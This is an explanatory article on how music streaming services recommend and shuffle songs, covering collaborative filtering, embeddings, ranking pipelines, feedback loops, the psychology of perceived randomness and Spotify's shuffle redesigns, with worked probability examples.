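# Personalised music recommendation and shuffling: their effects on choice, discovery and taste

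## How does a streaming service decide what to play?

Music streaming services such as Spotify, YouTube Music, France's Deezer and Russia's Yandex Music let people play songs on demand from a shared catalogue, either for a monthly fee or with advertisements. Anderson, Maystre and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic Effects on the Diversity of Consumption on Spotify*, put Spotify's catalogue at more than 50 million songs, which would take over three hundred years to play at three and a half minutes a song. Listeners look for some of what they hear themselves, and a recommender system supplies much of the rest. A recommender system is software that selects and ranks items for a person, usually from records of what that person and others have played.

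Some people fear that this software gives listeners more of what they already know, or steers everyone to the same hits. Others credit it with leading them to music they would not otherwise have found. Both views rest on assumptions about how it works.

### The ways a song reaches a listener

The most direct way to choose a song is to search for its title and play it. Listeners also save songs, albums and artists to a library, and build their own playlists. The service's staff compile editorial playlists, while an algorithm compiles personalised ones for each listener, such as Spotify's Discover Weekly or Deezer's Flow, a continuous personal mix. Radio on a streaming service is a stream of songs that software generates from a starting song. Autoplay adds recommended tracks when the chosen album or playlist ends. Shuffle plays an existing list in a scrambled order, normally without changing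 which songs are included, although Spotify's Smart Shuffle also adds recommended tracks to the session, according to Spotify's guide to recommendations (March 2026).

Researchers sort these routes by who picked the song. Organic listening covers plays the listener chose, by search or from a saved library or their own playlists. Programmed listening covers plays chosen by the service's algorithms or editors. Anderson and colleagues also count playlists made by other users as organic, while *Follow the guides* (Villermet, Poiroux and colleagues, 2021) splits programmed listening into editorial and algorithmic. Its data covered 8,639 paying Deezer subscribers in France through 2019. For roughly four in five of them, at least half of plays were organic. About one in nine relied on algorithms, which typically supplied 58% of their plays. Those figures are old, and habits differ between services.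 At Yandex Music, recommended playback accounts for a large share of listening time in 2026.

These categories overlap, which matters for much of the evidence in later sections. Spotify tells artists that for some personalised playlists, its editors pick a pool of songs and an algorithm then selects from it for each listener. Software ranks search results, yet a play from search counts as organic because the person supplied the query. If someone hears a song on Flow, likes it and saves it, every later play from the library also counts as organic. So organic listening is an imperfect stand-in for what a person would have played without a recommender.

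### Learning from other people's listening

Collaborative filtering predicts what a person will like from the behaviour of people with similar listening histories. Here are four invented listeners, with a tick for each song they have played often.

| Listener | "Yesterday" | "Imagine" | "River" | "Blue Monday" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | ✓ | ✓ | | |
| Ben | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | |
| Carla | ✓ | | | ✓ |
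| Dev | | | | ✓ |

Suppose the service is choosing a song that Ana has not played. It counts how many songs each other listener shares with her. Ben shares two, Carla one and Dev none. It then scores each candidate song by adding up the counts of the people who play it. "River" scores 2, from Ben. "Blue Monday" scores 1, from Carla, because Dev adds 0. The service offers Ana "River", even though "Blue Monday" has twice as many fans in the table and would rank higher on a popularity chart.

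That calculation uses no information about how the songs sound, so it can pick up similarities that no one has labelled. However, a song released this morning scores zero for everybody because its column is still empty. Engineers call this the cold-start problem. Content-based methods get round it by comparing the songs themselves, using genre tags, release details or features such as tempo and timbre that software extracts from the audio. But Deldjoo, Schedl and Knees (2021) point out in *Content-driven Music Recommendation* that a recommender which relies on the artist's name will mostly propose songs the person would have played anyway. Their survey of 55 articles found that models combining both kinds of data had been replacing those that use only one.

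With tens of millions of songs, most listeners have almost no songs in common, and a table of who played what becomes unwieldy. Services therefore compress it into an embedding, which gives each song a list of numbers that act as its position in a space. Songs that listeners group together sit close together in that space. Anderson and colleagues describe how Spotify built an embedding from playlists using word2vec, a method first developed for language. Word2vec learns the meaning of a word from the words that tend to surround it, and Spotify treated each playlist as a document and each song as a word. The model is trained to guess a hidden song from its neighbours in a playlist. Each song's numbers start out arbitrary, and each guess adjusts them slightly so that the right song would have scored higher. After enough guesses, songs that often appear alongside the same other songs have similar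 numbers. Spotify used more than 850 million playlists, mostly made by users, and dropped those that were too short, too long to have a theme or long neglected. It gave each song 40 numbers and retrained the whole embedding every day to include new music.

The same space can hold a listener. Spotify's 2020 method averaged the vectors of the songs a person had played, and the closeness of any song to that average is the cosine of the angle between them:

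$$\cos(s,\mu)=\frac{s\cdot\mu}{\lVert s\rVert\,\lVert\mu\rVert}$$

where $s$ is the song and $\mu$ the listener's average. A value of 1 means that the two point the same way. Take two dimensions instead of 40. A person has played the song at (1, 0) three times and the song at (0.8, 0.6) once, so the average is (0.95, 0.15). An unplayed song at (0.6, 0.8) has a cosine of about 0.72 with that average, and one at (0, 1) about 0.16, so the system prefers the song at (0.6, 0.8).

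Averaging a person's listening history into a single point can misrepresent their taste. Someone who plays funk and Gregorian chant equally ends up at a point between the two, where there may be nothing they want to hear. Newer systems mostly treat the history as a sequence of events, each recording a song and what the person did with it.

### From the catalogue to the screen

No service scores every song in detail each time someone opens the app. It narrows the catalogue in stages.

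Some tracks never reach the first stage. Spotify said in October 2026 that it had excluded more than 50 million tracks it classes as spam or "slop" from its recommendations that year (EconoTimes, *Spotify Excludes More Than 50 Million Tracks From Recommendations*, 2026). These tracks may still be in the catalogue.

The next step is candidate generation, in which several quick methods each propose songs that might suit the person, such as neighbours in the embedding space or new releases from artists they follow. *Gryphon* (Tikhonovich, Sorokin and colleagues, 2026) reports that at Yandex's music service, more than 15 generators produced 10,000 candidates per request, a light model called a pre-ranker cut these to 3,000, and a heavier model then ranked the remaining songs.

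That heavier model, the ranker, largely determines what the service plays. *Breaking the Loop* (Ranganathan, Moore and colleagues, 2026) describes the ranker behind the YouTube Music homepage, where songs, albums, playlists, artists and automatic mixes compete for space. For each candidate, it predicts how likely the person is to click, how long they will watch or listen, and several other kinds of engagement. It trains continuously on the past four weeks of logs and learns to imitate a larger model trained on data from YouTube itself. Rankers differ in their inputs. Spotify lists searches, plays, skips and saves, along with the listener's language, age, device and rough location, current trends, and facts about the content such as genre and release date.

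The service then combines these predictions into one score, and the formula it uses affects the ranking. Suppose it multiplied the chance of a click by the expected minutes of listening. A three-minute song with a 30% chance of a click would score 0.9. A 40-minute mix with a 5% chance would score 2 and rank first, although the person is six times as likely to click on the song. Real formulas combine more predictions, and someone has to choose how much weight each one gets.

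Sorting by score alone can fill the screen with near-duplicates, for instance five songs by one artist. Diversification corrects for that by lowering items that resemble the ones already chosen. YouTube Music spreads out artists in this way. Deezer's Daily Mix, which offers each user five personalised playlists of fifty tracks a day, uses a method called maximum marginal relevance to choose the clusters of similar artists behind them, according to *Music Playlist Captioning at Scale with Large Language Models* (2026). In its general form the method picks, at each turn, the candidate $c$ with the highest value of

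$$\lambda\,\mathrm{rel}(c)-(1-\lambda)\max_{d\in D}\mathrm{sim}(c,d)$$

Here $\mathrm{rel}(c)$ is how well the candidate fits the listener, $D$ is the set already chosen, and $\mathrm{sim}$ measures how alike two candidates are. When $\lambda$ is 1, the method ignores variety, and a lower $\lambda$ gives more variety but a somewhat poorer fit.

Then the app displays the result. It logs each item that appears on the screen as an impression, along with any click or listening that followed. Position makes these logs harder to interpret, because people click more on items at the top, where a music homepage often puts familiar tracks for quick access. YouTube Music also demotes items that it has displayed too often. The log becomes training data, sometimes quickly. *Sona Technical Report* (2026), from Yandex, reports that half of all listening events reach an updated live model within 45 minutes.

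### What language models have added

Since 2025 engineers have adapted the method behind chatbots, predicting the next word of a text, to predict the next song. The model needs a code for each song that it can generate as it would a word. Yandex gives every track a semantic ID made of three numbers, each with 32,000 possible values. The numbers run from broad to specific categories, so the codes of related tracks start the same way. Yandex feeds the first 90 seconds of audio, with the title, artists and tags, into Qwen2.5-Omni, a language model that also accepts sound. A second network moves tracks closer together if they attract similar listening, and a clustering step turns the result into the three numbers. Because much of the code comes from the recording, the model can apply what it has learned about older tracks to a new one.

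The recommender uses a person's history to generate codes for what to play next. Tikhonovich and colleagues ran a week-long trial in which one such model replaced all of Yandex's candidate generators and the pre-ranker. It passed 1,000 candidates to the old ranker, and total listening time did not change significantly. Yandex's later system, Sona, also replaced the final ranker, so a single model now does the job of the whole cascade in My Vibe on smart speakers. My Vibe is a stream that starts without the listener naming any artist, genre or mood. Listening time rose when Yandex's engineers tested Sona there.

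Language models also let people, including product teams, steer recommendations in words. *Deploying Semantic ID-based Generative Retrieval for Large-Scale Podcast Discovery at Spotify* (D'Amico, De Nadai et al., 2026) describes a recommender for podcasts, not music, in which one term in the instruction switches the output between familiar and unfamiliar shows. *A Unified Language Model for Large Scale Search, Recommendation, and Reasoning* (De Nadai, D'Amico et al., 2026) presents a single model that handles search, recommendation and written explanation over more than 10 million items, though it was tested only offline, on stored data. *AI Product Management at Spotify* (Lindström, Vohra and Corona, 2026) reports that by November 2026 several Spotify product teams were building on one in-house language model made for recommendations.

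Spotify's *Prompted Playlist in Beta Coming to Premium Listeners in More Markets* describes a feature that builds a playlist from a written request and the person's entire listening history, with a line on why each song is there. Spotify began testing it in New Zealand in December 2025, and by late February 2026 had extended it to the United States, Canada and four more countries. In July 2026 the company began testing a conversational assistant that also answers questions, such as when a person first listened to a song. Yildirim (2026), in *Spotify Claims It Is 'Unusually Well-Positioned' for an Agentic AI Takeover*, reports that Spotify plans to let people ask another firm's AI assistant for a running playlist while its own systems still choose the songs. Such plays fall between the categories above because the person describes what they want and the service picks the music, but by the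 definition used here they are programmed.

Streaming services still use embeddings, but they can combine them with text. *Textual User Taste* (Damianou, 2026) describes taste profiles that a language model writes from listening behaviour, which Spotify has deployed for millions of users. Adding these profiles to embeddings improves predictions. People can also read and edit the profiles, which they can't do with embeddings because those are lists of numbers. The profiles work well for requests for more of something, but poorly for negation and short-lived changes in what someone wants.

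### The feedback loop

All these systems learn from listening logs that include plays caused by their own earlier recommendations, a cycle researchers call a feedback loop. Ranganathan and colleagues describe how this happens in rankers that retrain continuously. The model learns that people tend to click on songs they have played before, so it ranks those songs highly. Listeners then see and play them, and those plays become new evidence for the same songs in the next round of training.

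The loop does not correct itself. Suppose one slot on a listener's homepage goes to whichever of two songs the service predicts the listener is more likely to play. The listener knows one song well and has never heard the other.

| | Familiar song | Unheard song |
|---|---|---|
| Times shown in the past four weeks | 100 | 0 |
| Plays | 30 | 0 |
| Model's estimate of the chance of a play | 30% | 5% |
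| True chance of a play | 30% | 40% |

The 5% is a low default for a song with no listening history. The model picks the familiar song, shows it 100 more times and gets about 30 more plays, which confirms its estimate for that song. Its estimate for the other song is badly wrong but doesn't change, because the song isn't shown and the log gains no data on it. A month later, the table and the homepage look the same.

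Suppose the service shows the unheard song anyway, and the model treats its 5% default as if it rested on ten earlier showings. After ten real showings and four plays, the model's estimate is (0.5 + 4) / 20, or about 23%. After thirty showings and twelve plays, it is about 31%, which is high enough for the new song to take the slot. Giving a song these trial showings is called exploration. If the true chance had been 5% after all, the thirty showings would have produced seven or eight fewer plays than the familiar song would have. Services limit exploration because such losses would add up across all the unheard songs in the catalogue. A later section covers YouTube Music's live experiments on ways out of the loop.

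The feedback loop is hard to judge because it reinforces a real preference for familiar music. People replay songs they love far more than they rewatch films, and Yandex's engineers model repeat plays rather than filtering them out. They see a lasting tension between playing familiar tracks, which reliably hold attention now, and introducing new favourites, which bring a benefit later. A listening log full of repeats may therefore come from a listener who wants them or from one who has been offered little else, and the log alone is not enough to tell which.

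The cycle also extends beyond one person's homepage. Yandex's second network learns which tracks belong together from pairs of tracks. At least 220 million of these pairs come from sets of songs that the existing recommender had already served together, compared with 20 million from the other source. Earlier recommendations therefore shape the associations that later ones use. Something similar can happen at Spotify when a listener adds a recommended song to a playlist, which gives the service new evidence about which songs go together.

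### Terms for variety

Popularity bias is the tendency of a recommender to favour items that already have many plays. It arises because a song with many plays has more entries in its column of the table, and the ranker's estimate for it is based on more data. New releases by famous artists can also benefit from this bias.

Novelty means that an item is new to the listener, regardless of when it was released, so a 1965 recording can be novel. In practice a service can only check its own records, so Ranganathan and colleagues count as discovery any item the user has not engaged with on the platform, even a song the user played often on CD twenty years ago.

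Individual diversity is how varied one person's listening is. Anderson and colleagues observe that if a researcher measures only how evenly plays are spread over songs, a person who alternates two Beatles songs looks just as diverse as one who alternates a funk song and a Gregorian chant. Distances between songs in an embedding distinguish the two listeners. Anderson and colleagues used such distances to compare organic with programmed listening on Spotify, and the results are in the section on whether recommendations narrow what each person hears.

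Aggregate diversity is how varied listening is across all users. It can fall even as individual diversity rises. If ten listeners each play a single, different genre, and a recommender leads them all to play the same three popular genres instead, each person's range grows from one genre to three while the population's shrinks from ten to three. Researchers call this growing similarity in people's listening homogenisation.

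The best-known worry about personalised recommendation is the filter bubble, an idea the American activist Eli Pariser put forward in his 2011 book *The Filter Bubble*. As Anderson and colleagues paraphrase it, recommenders and other personalised algorithms could expose people to an ever smaller and more focused range of content that they are likely to agree with. Pariser was writing mainly about news and web search. Agreement doesn't fit music as well, so there the claim becomes that personalisation confines a person to a narrow range of songs without their choosing it. Narrow listening alone would not show this, since many people had narrow tastes when they bought records.

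## Why does a random shuffle not sound random?

Shuffle needs no information about the listener. The simplest kind puts a playlist into a uniform random order, so every possible order is equally likely. Owners of Apple's iPod, a portable player launched in 2001, nevertheless complained that it kept returning to certain artists. Spotify users later made similar complaints, and according to The Independent's *Why 'random' shuffle feels far from random*, some suspected that record labels had paid for extra plays. Spotify was using a uniform shuffle at the time.

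These listeners may have misjudged what chance produces. The players may really have shuffled unevenly, or people may have wanted more variety than a random order gave them.

### Drawing a uniform order

The standard method is the Fisher-Yates shuffle, which the statisticians Ronald Fisher and Frank Yates described in 1938 as a pencil-and-paper procedure. *Ruffle* (Presti, Avanzini and colleagues, 2021) describes it as drawing songs at random from a set, one at a time, until none remains. A computer usually does this within the list itself. It picks a random song from those not yet settled, swaps it with the last of them, and then leaves that last position alone. Here is one run on five songs, filling the playlist from the end.

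| Step | Number drawn | Songs still to place | Settled songs, in playing order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | A B C D E | |
| 1 | 2, from 1 to 5 | A E C D | B |
| 2 | 4, from 1 to 4 | A E C | D B |
| 3 | 1, from 1 to 3 | C E | A D B |
| 4 | 1, from 1 to 2 | E | C A D B |

E takes the one place left, so the playlist runs E, C, A, D, B. The chance of these four draws is 1/5 × 1/4 × 1/3 × 1/2, or 1 in 120. Each of the 120 possible orders of five songs comes from exactly one sequence of draws, so all of them are equally likely.

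A small programming mistake would make the shuffle unfair. Suppose a program shuffling five songs drew from all five positions at each of five steps. There would be 5⁵ = 3,125 equally likely sequences of draws but only 120 possible orders. Because 3,125 is not divisible by 120, some orders would come up more often than others. Poor random numbers can also bias the result. It is therefore reasonable to ask whether a particular player shuffles fairly.

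### What chance does to a playlist

Take a 20-song playlist with four songs by one artist. To find how often at least two of them fall side by side, it is easier to count the orders in which none do. Lay out the other 16 songs in a row. They leave 17 gaps, counting both ends, and the artist's four songs stay apart only if each goes into a different gap. There are 2,380 ways to choose four gaps from 17, and 4,845 ways to choose four places from 20 with no restriction. The chance of at least one pair of neighbours is therefore

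$$1-\frac{\binom{17}{4}}{\binom{20}{4}}=1-\frac{2380}{4845}\approx 0.51$$

So the artist plays twice in a row in about half of all shuffles.

In a playlist of five artists with four songs each, three of the 19 songs that could follow any given song are by the same artist, so the chance of a match is 3/19. The playlist has 19 pairs of neighbouring songs, and on average 19 × 3/19 = 3 of those pairs are by the same artist. A longer calculation gives the share of shuffles with no such pairs as about 4%.

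Chance also repeats songs between sessions. Suppose someone shuffles a 100-song playlist, hears ten songs and stops, then shuffles again the next day and hears ten more. The second session contains nothing from the first only if its first song is one of the 90 unheard ones, its second is one of the 89 left among 99, and so on:

$$1-\frac{90}{100}\times\frac{89}{99}\times\cdots\times\frac{81}{91}\approx 0.67$$

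At least one song comes back about two times in three, even though nine-tenths of the playlist was unheard after the first day.

*Does Your iPod Really Play Favorites?* (Froelich, Duckworth and Culhane, 2009) makes similar calculations for the best-known complaint. Steven Levy, a *Newsweek* journalist, wrote in 2005 that his iPod, which held about 3,000 songs, seemed to favour the band Steely Dan. He also used Autofill, which picks about 120 songs at random to fill a smaller player, and more than once found three tracks from one album, which "seemed to defy the odds." The chance of getting three or more tracks from a particular 12-song album is only about 1%. But Levy would have been just as surprised by three tracks from any other album. If the library consists of 250 such albums, the chance that at least one supplies three or more is 94%.

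Froelich and colleagues compare this with the birthday paradox. In a group of 25 people, the chance that two share a birthday is more than half, while the chance that someone shares yours is under 7%. People who notice the first kind of match tend to estimate the chance of the second.

### How people judge random orders

In psychology, the perceived randomness of an order is how random it seems to a person, as distinct from how it was generated. Most experiments on perceived randomness use coin tosses or strings of two symbols. A useful measure is the alternation rate, the share of steps at which the symbol changes. In XXOX, the symbol changes at two of the three steps. A long sequence of fair coin tosses has an alternation rate of about 0.5.

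Falk and Konold (1997), in *Making Sense of Randomness*, asked 97 students to rate strings of 21 Xs and Os by how likely each was to have come from a fair coin. The strings had alternation rates from 0.1 to 1. In another experiment, 175 students rated strings of 41 symbols. The results closely matched those of an earlier study by Falk. The table combines all three sets of ratings, from 491 people in total. Ratings run from 0 for the string that seemed least random to 1 for the one that seemed most random. Entropy measures how unpredictable each symbol is, given the one before it, and has a maximum of 1.

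| Alternation rate | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived randomness | 0.41 | 0.66 | 0.83 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Entropy | 0.88 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.72 |

People rated strings that switch too often as the most random. Strings with switching rates of 0.3 and 0.7 are equally far from chance, but people readily noticed that the first repeated too often and missed that the second switched too often.

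Bar-Hillel and Wagenaar (1991), in *The perception of randomness*, reviewed earlier work and found the same tendency both when people judge sequences and when they make them up. They explain it by local representativeness, the expectation that even a short stretch will look like the whole, with balanced proportions and no streaks. Falk and Konold suggest instead that people try to summarise a string in their heads and call it random when they fail. A run can be summarised as "six Xs", but a stretch that keeps switching is harder to remember. They had 80 other people memorise the same strings, and the time this took had a correlation of 0.94 with the randomness ratings, compared with 0.63 for entropy. However, their experiments cannot separate the two accounts, because the strings that look most representative are also the hardest to encode.

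Gronchi and Sloman (2021), in *Regular and random judgements are not two sides of the same coin*, found signs that people use both quick judgement and a search for patterns. They showed 40 students pairs of eight-symbol strings of Xs and Os. Students who had to pick the random string answered quickly, however complex the strings were. Those who had to pick the regular one took longer as complexity rose, as if searching for a pattern. A listener who suspects that a shuffle favours certain songs is probably searching too, and a playlist contains far more possible patterns, such as shared artists, albums, moods and even titles that start with the same letter.

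*Automating the science of mind using agent-driven theory discovery and experimentation* (Prystawski, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) used AI agents to design and run online experiments in which 359 people chose which of two coin-flip sequences seemed more random. As in earlier work, people favoured sequences that alternated more than chance produces, at a rate of 0.66, where 0.5 would mean no preference. The model that best fitted their choices gave each person their own ideal alternation rate and dislike of long streaks, so two people could reasonably disagree about whether the same shuffle sounds random.

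Calling all this a bias may be too harsh. Warren, Gostoli and colleagues (2017), in *A Re-Examination of “Bias” in Human Randomness Perception*, point out that people see random events in short stretches and remember only the last few. In 20 tosses of a fair coin, four heads in a row fail to appear about half the time, while three heads followed by a tail fail to appear only about a quarter of the time. The two sequences still appear equally often on average, because streaks bunch together when they occur. Someone who has seen mostly short stretches would have good reason to think long streaks are unusual.

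The coin results do not carry over directly to music, since a playlist has more than two artists. In the example with five artists, a uniformly random order changes artist at 84% of steps on average (16 of every 19). If listeners have the same preference with music, they would expect a figure closer to 100%. That would fit the complaints, but the coin experiments do not test it.

### The clustering illusion and the gambler's fallacy

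People often confuse two mistakes about chance here. In the clustering illusion, a person looks back at random data, sees a small cluster and wrongly concludes that chance did not produce it. The gambler's fallacy is a mistaken prediction about what comes next. For example, someone who has seen five heads in a row believes that tails has become more likely on the next toss, although earlier tosses do not affect it.

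A listener who hears two songs by one artist in a row and calls the player unfair is showing the clustering illusion, the tendency to see a pattern in random clusters. The Independent attributes the feeling that shuffle is rigged to the gambler's fallacy, but this is an awkward fit because that fallacy concerns predictions and the listener is not making one.

Within one shuffle, the gambler's reasoning is correct, because a run of songs by one artist makes another artist more likely to come next. Farmer, Warren and Hahn (2017), in *Who “Believes” in the Gambler’s Fallacy and Why?*, note that this reasoning is no fallacy when each draw removes an item from the pool, and a shuffled playlist removes each song as it plays. If a playlist has four songs by each of five artists, the chance that it opens with a given artist is 4/20, or 20%. If it does, the chance that the next song is also theirs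 is 3/19, about 16%. After two in a row it is 2/18, about 11%, and after three it is 1/17, about 6%. Ayton and Fischer (2004), in *The hot hand fallacy and the gambler's fallacy*, propose that people acquire the gambler's fallacy from natural sequences that work like this.

The gambler's fallacy can arise between sessions, because each new shuffle starts from the full list. In the 100-song example, a song has a 10% chance of appearing in today's ten whether or not it played yesterday, so it is a mistake to think yesterday's songs are less likely today. Months after buying "Wild Thing", Levy was still waiting for the iPod to play it. If Levy heard 30 of the 3,000 songs before each reshuffle, there would be about a 50% chance of not hearing it in the first 68 shuffles, and it would be no more likely to play in the 69th than in the first.

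Farmer and colleagues also found evidence that people can be suspicious of streaks without believing the fallacy. They asked 118 people how they would bet after five heads. Eighty per cent chose tails, but three-quarters of those said that heads and tails were equally likely, which makes tails as good a bet as heads. Only about one in five participants held the fallacy outright. The two groups did not differ in how often they switched when they made up their own coin sequences. A listener who understands shuffle could likewise still find a streak odd.

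### Was the iPod uneven?

The calculations account for Levy's album clusters, but not for his impression that Steely Dan seemed to turn up two or three times in the first hour. With 50 of the band's songs among 3,000, the chance of two or more in the first 20 songs is about 4%, so it would happen now and then, but not regularly. Levy's memory may be selective, because he kept no systematic record and people remember songs that mean something to them. Froelich and colleagues accepted that the calculations alone could not refute the claim, and Apple had not released its code, so they tested their own iPods.

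They shuffled a playlist, counted how many songs from a particular group appeared early, and repeated this 100 or 200 times. For each group, they used a chi-square test to compare the counts with those expected from a uniform shuffle. The p-value is the probability of a mismatch at least as large as the one observed if the shuffle is fair, and they took anything below 0.05 as evidence against a fair shuffle.

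| Group counted | Where they counted | Shuffles | Average expected | Average found | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faith Hill, 3 songs of 240 | First 60 | 100 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.10 |
| Queen, 14 of 240 | First 60 | 100 | 3.50 | 3.55 | 0.65 |
| Jimmy Buffett, 31 of 240 | First 60 | 100 | 7.75 | 7.57 | 0.89 |
| Recently added, 20 of 40 | First 10 | 200 | 5.00 | 5.12 | 0.91 |
| Bought from Apple, 20 of 40 | First 10 | 200 | 5.00 | 5.01 | 0.82 |

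None of the five tests found favouritism. They rule out a large preference for these groups, such as one that doubled an artist's appearances, but they could miss a slight one. In the Buffett test, chance alone typically moves the average over 100 shuffles by about 0.2 songs either way, so a bias of 2 or 3% would be hard to detect. The tests also didn't examine which songs played next to each other. A player could put the right number of Queen songs in the first 60 and still bunch them together, which is what many people complain about. Froelich and colleagues say that their tests are not definitive proof that the shuffle is random.

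### Wanting variety is not a mistake

A person can know that two songs by one artist play back to back in half of all shuffles and still dislike it when they do. Probability can't make that preference wrong, but it would be a mistake to infer from the neighbouring songs that the player must be rigged. Programmers like a uniform order because it favours no song, but that doesn't make it the best order for listening.

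The word "random" can hide this difference, because in everyday speech it often just means "mixed up". Presti and colleagues surveyed 84 Italian listeners, most of them under 25. Seven wrote, in answer to an open question, that a shuffle should be as random as possible. The survey then asked whether the genre, artist, album and other features should change from song to song, stay the same or not matter. Someone who wanted a uniform shuffle would answer "not matter" throughout, yet nearly all seven wanted the artist and album to change and the genre to stay the same. Presti and colleagues take this as another sign that people don't understand randomness. But these listeners may equally have understood chance well enough and used "random" to mean an order that varies in some respects and stays consistent in others.

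The other respondents wanted many different things. The 84 people gave 49 different combinations of answers. Eight people chose the most common one, that everything should change, and only four said that nothing mattered. Eight of the written comments asked for very different sequences from one session to the next, which a uniform shuffle often fails to deliver on a short playlist. These are stated preferences from a small sample, and people might not notice the same things while listening. But they suggest that at least some of the complaints come from a wish for variety, and that explaining probability to these listeners would not satisfy them.

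Spotify's experience also supports this, though less clearly. In 2014 it replaced its uniform shuffle with one that spaces artists out, and it changed the design again in 2025 (see the next section). After the first change, the Spotify developer Mattias Petter Johansson said that users were still telling the company its shuffle wasn't random. By then they were right, because an order that keeps artists apart is not uniformly random. Some may have been complaining about a problem that spacing artists doesn't fix, such as hearing the same songs every day.

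## How do streaming services shuffle, and what does the order change?

Apple faced complaints about shuffle nine years before Spotify changed its own method, and it responded by letting listeners adjust the order. In September 2005 Apple (2005) released iTunes 5, a new version of its desktop music player, with a feature called Smart Shuffle. MacDailyNews' *What's new in Apple's iTunes 5* (2005) describes a slider, running from "more likely" through "random" to "less likely", that set how often iTunes played several songs in a row by the same artist or from the same album. Listeners could also shuffle whole albums while keeping each album's tracks in order.

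Popular Science's *A brief history of shuffling your songs, from Apple to Adele* quotes Steve Jobs, Apple's chief executive, explaining the feature: "we're making it less random to make it feel more random". His explanation fits only one end of the slider. Listeners who liked hearing three songs from an album together could push it the other way, which also made the order less random.

### Spotify's even spacing

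Spotify used the Fisher-Yates shuffle from its launch until 2014, when it began to spread each artist's songs across the playlist. Its engineers adapted a method that the software engineer Martin Fiedler had published in 2007, which they found complicated and sometimes slow. Spotify's *How to shuffle songs?* (2014) compares the problem to dithering, which turns a grey picture into black and white dots. If a program picks each dot's colour in a separate random draw, the black dots clump together, so better methods space them out.

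Suppose a playlist has four songs by artist A, two by B and one each by C and D. The method treats the playlist as a line from 0 to 1 and places each artist's songs along it separately. It spaces A's four songs about 25% of the line apart, varying each gap between roughly 20% and 30% to make the pattern less obvious. It also starts each artist at a random point, because otherwise every artist's first song would land at 0. The numbers below are invented and assume that B's gap varies in the same proportion.

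| Artist | Random start | Gaps | Positions on the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, four songs | 0.10 | 0.22, 0.28, 0.25 | 0.10, 0.32, 0.60, 0.85 |
| B, two songs | 0.21 | 0.45 | 0.21, 0.66 |
| C, one song | 0.47 | | 0.47 |
| D, one song | 0.93 | | 0.93 |

The last step merges the four rows by position, which gives A B A C A B A D. The method also shuffles each artist's songs among themselves, so A's first song is picked at random.

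No two of A's songs are adjacent in this order, which happens in only 1 of every 14 uniform shuffles of the same playlist. But the method can still put A's songs next to each other. If C had started at 0.70, A's second and third songs would have been adjacent.

In a longer playlist this is rare. In the previous section's example, four of the 20 songs were by one artist, who played twice in a row in about half of all uniform shuffles. Suppose the other 16 songs are all by different artists, so that each lands at a random point on the line. The chance that none of the 16 lands in a gap between two of the artist's songs is 0.75¹⁶, or about 1%, if the gap covers a quarter of the line. Allowing for all three gaps and their varying lengths, the artist plays twice in a row in just under 4% of shuffles.

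In *Shuffle*, which explains a redesign of November 2025, Spotify's engineers wrote that shuffle had been purely random for the previous five years, so the artist spacing must have ended by about 2020. They gave no reason for dropping it. By this account, people who complained about clusters between about 2020 and late 2025 were hearing what a uniform shuffle produces. Many accounts treat the spacing as the way Spotify has shuffled ever since it was introduced. Presti and colleagues described it as the company's current method in 2021, and Popular Science did the same late that year.

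### Fewer Repeats

In November 2025 Spotify made a mode called Fewer Repeats the default for subscribers to Premium, its paid tier. They can use the playback settings to switch back to the uniform order, which Spotify calls Standard Shuffle.

Standard Shuffle gives every song a number from a widely used random number generator, the Mersenne Twister, and plays the songs in order of their numbers. Fewer Repeats produces several random orders and scores each for freshness, deducting points for songs the person has played recently, in that playlist or anywhere on Spotify. The deduction is larger for songs played more recently and for songs nearer the front of the order. The app plays the order with the highest score.

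Spotify's engineers wrote, "We're not changing the math behind randomness", because they only choose the freshest of several random orders. A four-song playlist is enough to test that claim. Suppose the listener has recently played only song A, and the app draws two orders. A comes first in the chosen order only if it came first in both, which has a 1/16 chance, compared with 1/4 for a single random order.

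| Place of song A | First | Second | Third | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform shuffle | 4/16 | 4/16 | 4/16 | 4/16 |
| Fresher of two orders | 1/16 | 3/16 | 5/16 | 7/16 |

Each of the two orders is uniformly random, but the order the listener hears is not uniformly random, because it has been chosen over the other. The same happens when a listener keeps tapping Spotify's reshuffle button until they like the opening songs.

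The general result takes one more step. Rank every possible order by freshness, from 0 for the stalest to 1 for the freshest, and call an order's rank $u$. One random draw falls below rank $u$ with probability $u$. The best of $k$ draws falls below it only if all $k$ of them do, which has probability $u^k$. The slope of $u^k$ then shows how likely an order at rank $u$ is, compared with a uniform shuffle:

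$$k\,u^{k-1}$$

With two draws this is $2u$. The freshest order is twice as likely as with one draw, an order in the middle is equally likely, and an order a quarter of the way up is half as likely. The stalest orders almost never play. This matches the four-song example, where the orders with A last fill the top quarter of the ranking. The average of $2u$ there is 1.75, so their combined probability rises from 4/16 to 7/16.

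Spotify's post does not give the number of draws, and the effect depends heavily on it. The last column of the next table uses the 100-song playlist from the previous section, where a listener heard ten songs yesterday and hears ten today. For simplicity, the calculation assumes that the score only counts how many of yesterday's songs are in today's first ten.

| Orders drawn | Chance of playing one from the stalest half | Chance of playing one from the freshest tenth | Chance that today's ten include a song from yesterday's |
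|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (uniform) | 50% | 10% | 67% |
| 2 | 25% | 19% | 45% |
| 5 | 3% | 41% | 13% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 65% | 2% |

Spotify's claim is therefore true only of the orders it draws, not of the one it plays. The change makes the queue barely more predictable, because a hundred songs have about 10¹⁵⁸ possible orders and drawing two at most doubles the chance of any one of them. But Fewer Repeats does not give every song the same chance of coming early, as a uniform shuffle did.

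The two redesigns also address different complaints. The 2014 method separated songs by the same artist but did not use data from earlier sessions. Fewer Repeats uses the person's listening history, but its published score doesn't separate songs by the same artist, so clusters should be about as common as in a uniformly random order. Spotify's engineers said they were experimenting with artist diversity as a further factor.

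Shuffle software doesn't always work as its designers describe. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *Is Spotify's shuffle actually random?* that a Reddit user checked their streaming history for a 2,000-song playlist and found that the same 72 songs had played in the same order on consecutive days, with Fewer Repeats switched on. A fresh shuffle of that playlist has only about a 1 in 8 billion chance of opening with three particular songs in a given order, so chance can't explain a repeat of 72. Siddiqui suggests that the app may have stored an old queue or reused a seed, the random number generator's starting number, which would produce the same order again. This is one person's log and the cause is unknown, but it is much better evidence of a fault than a feeling that certain artists come up too often.

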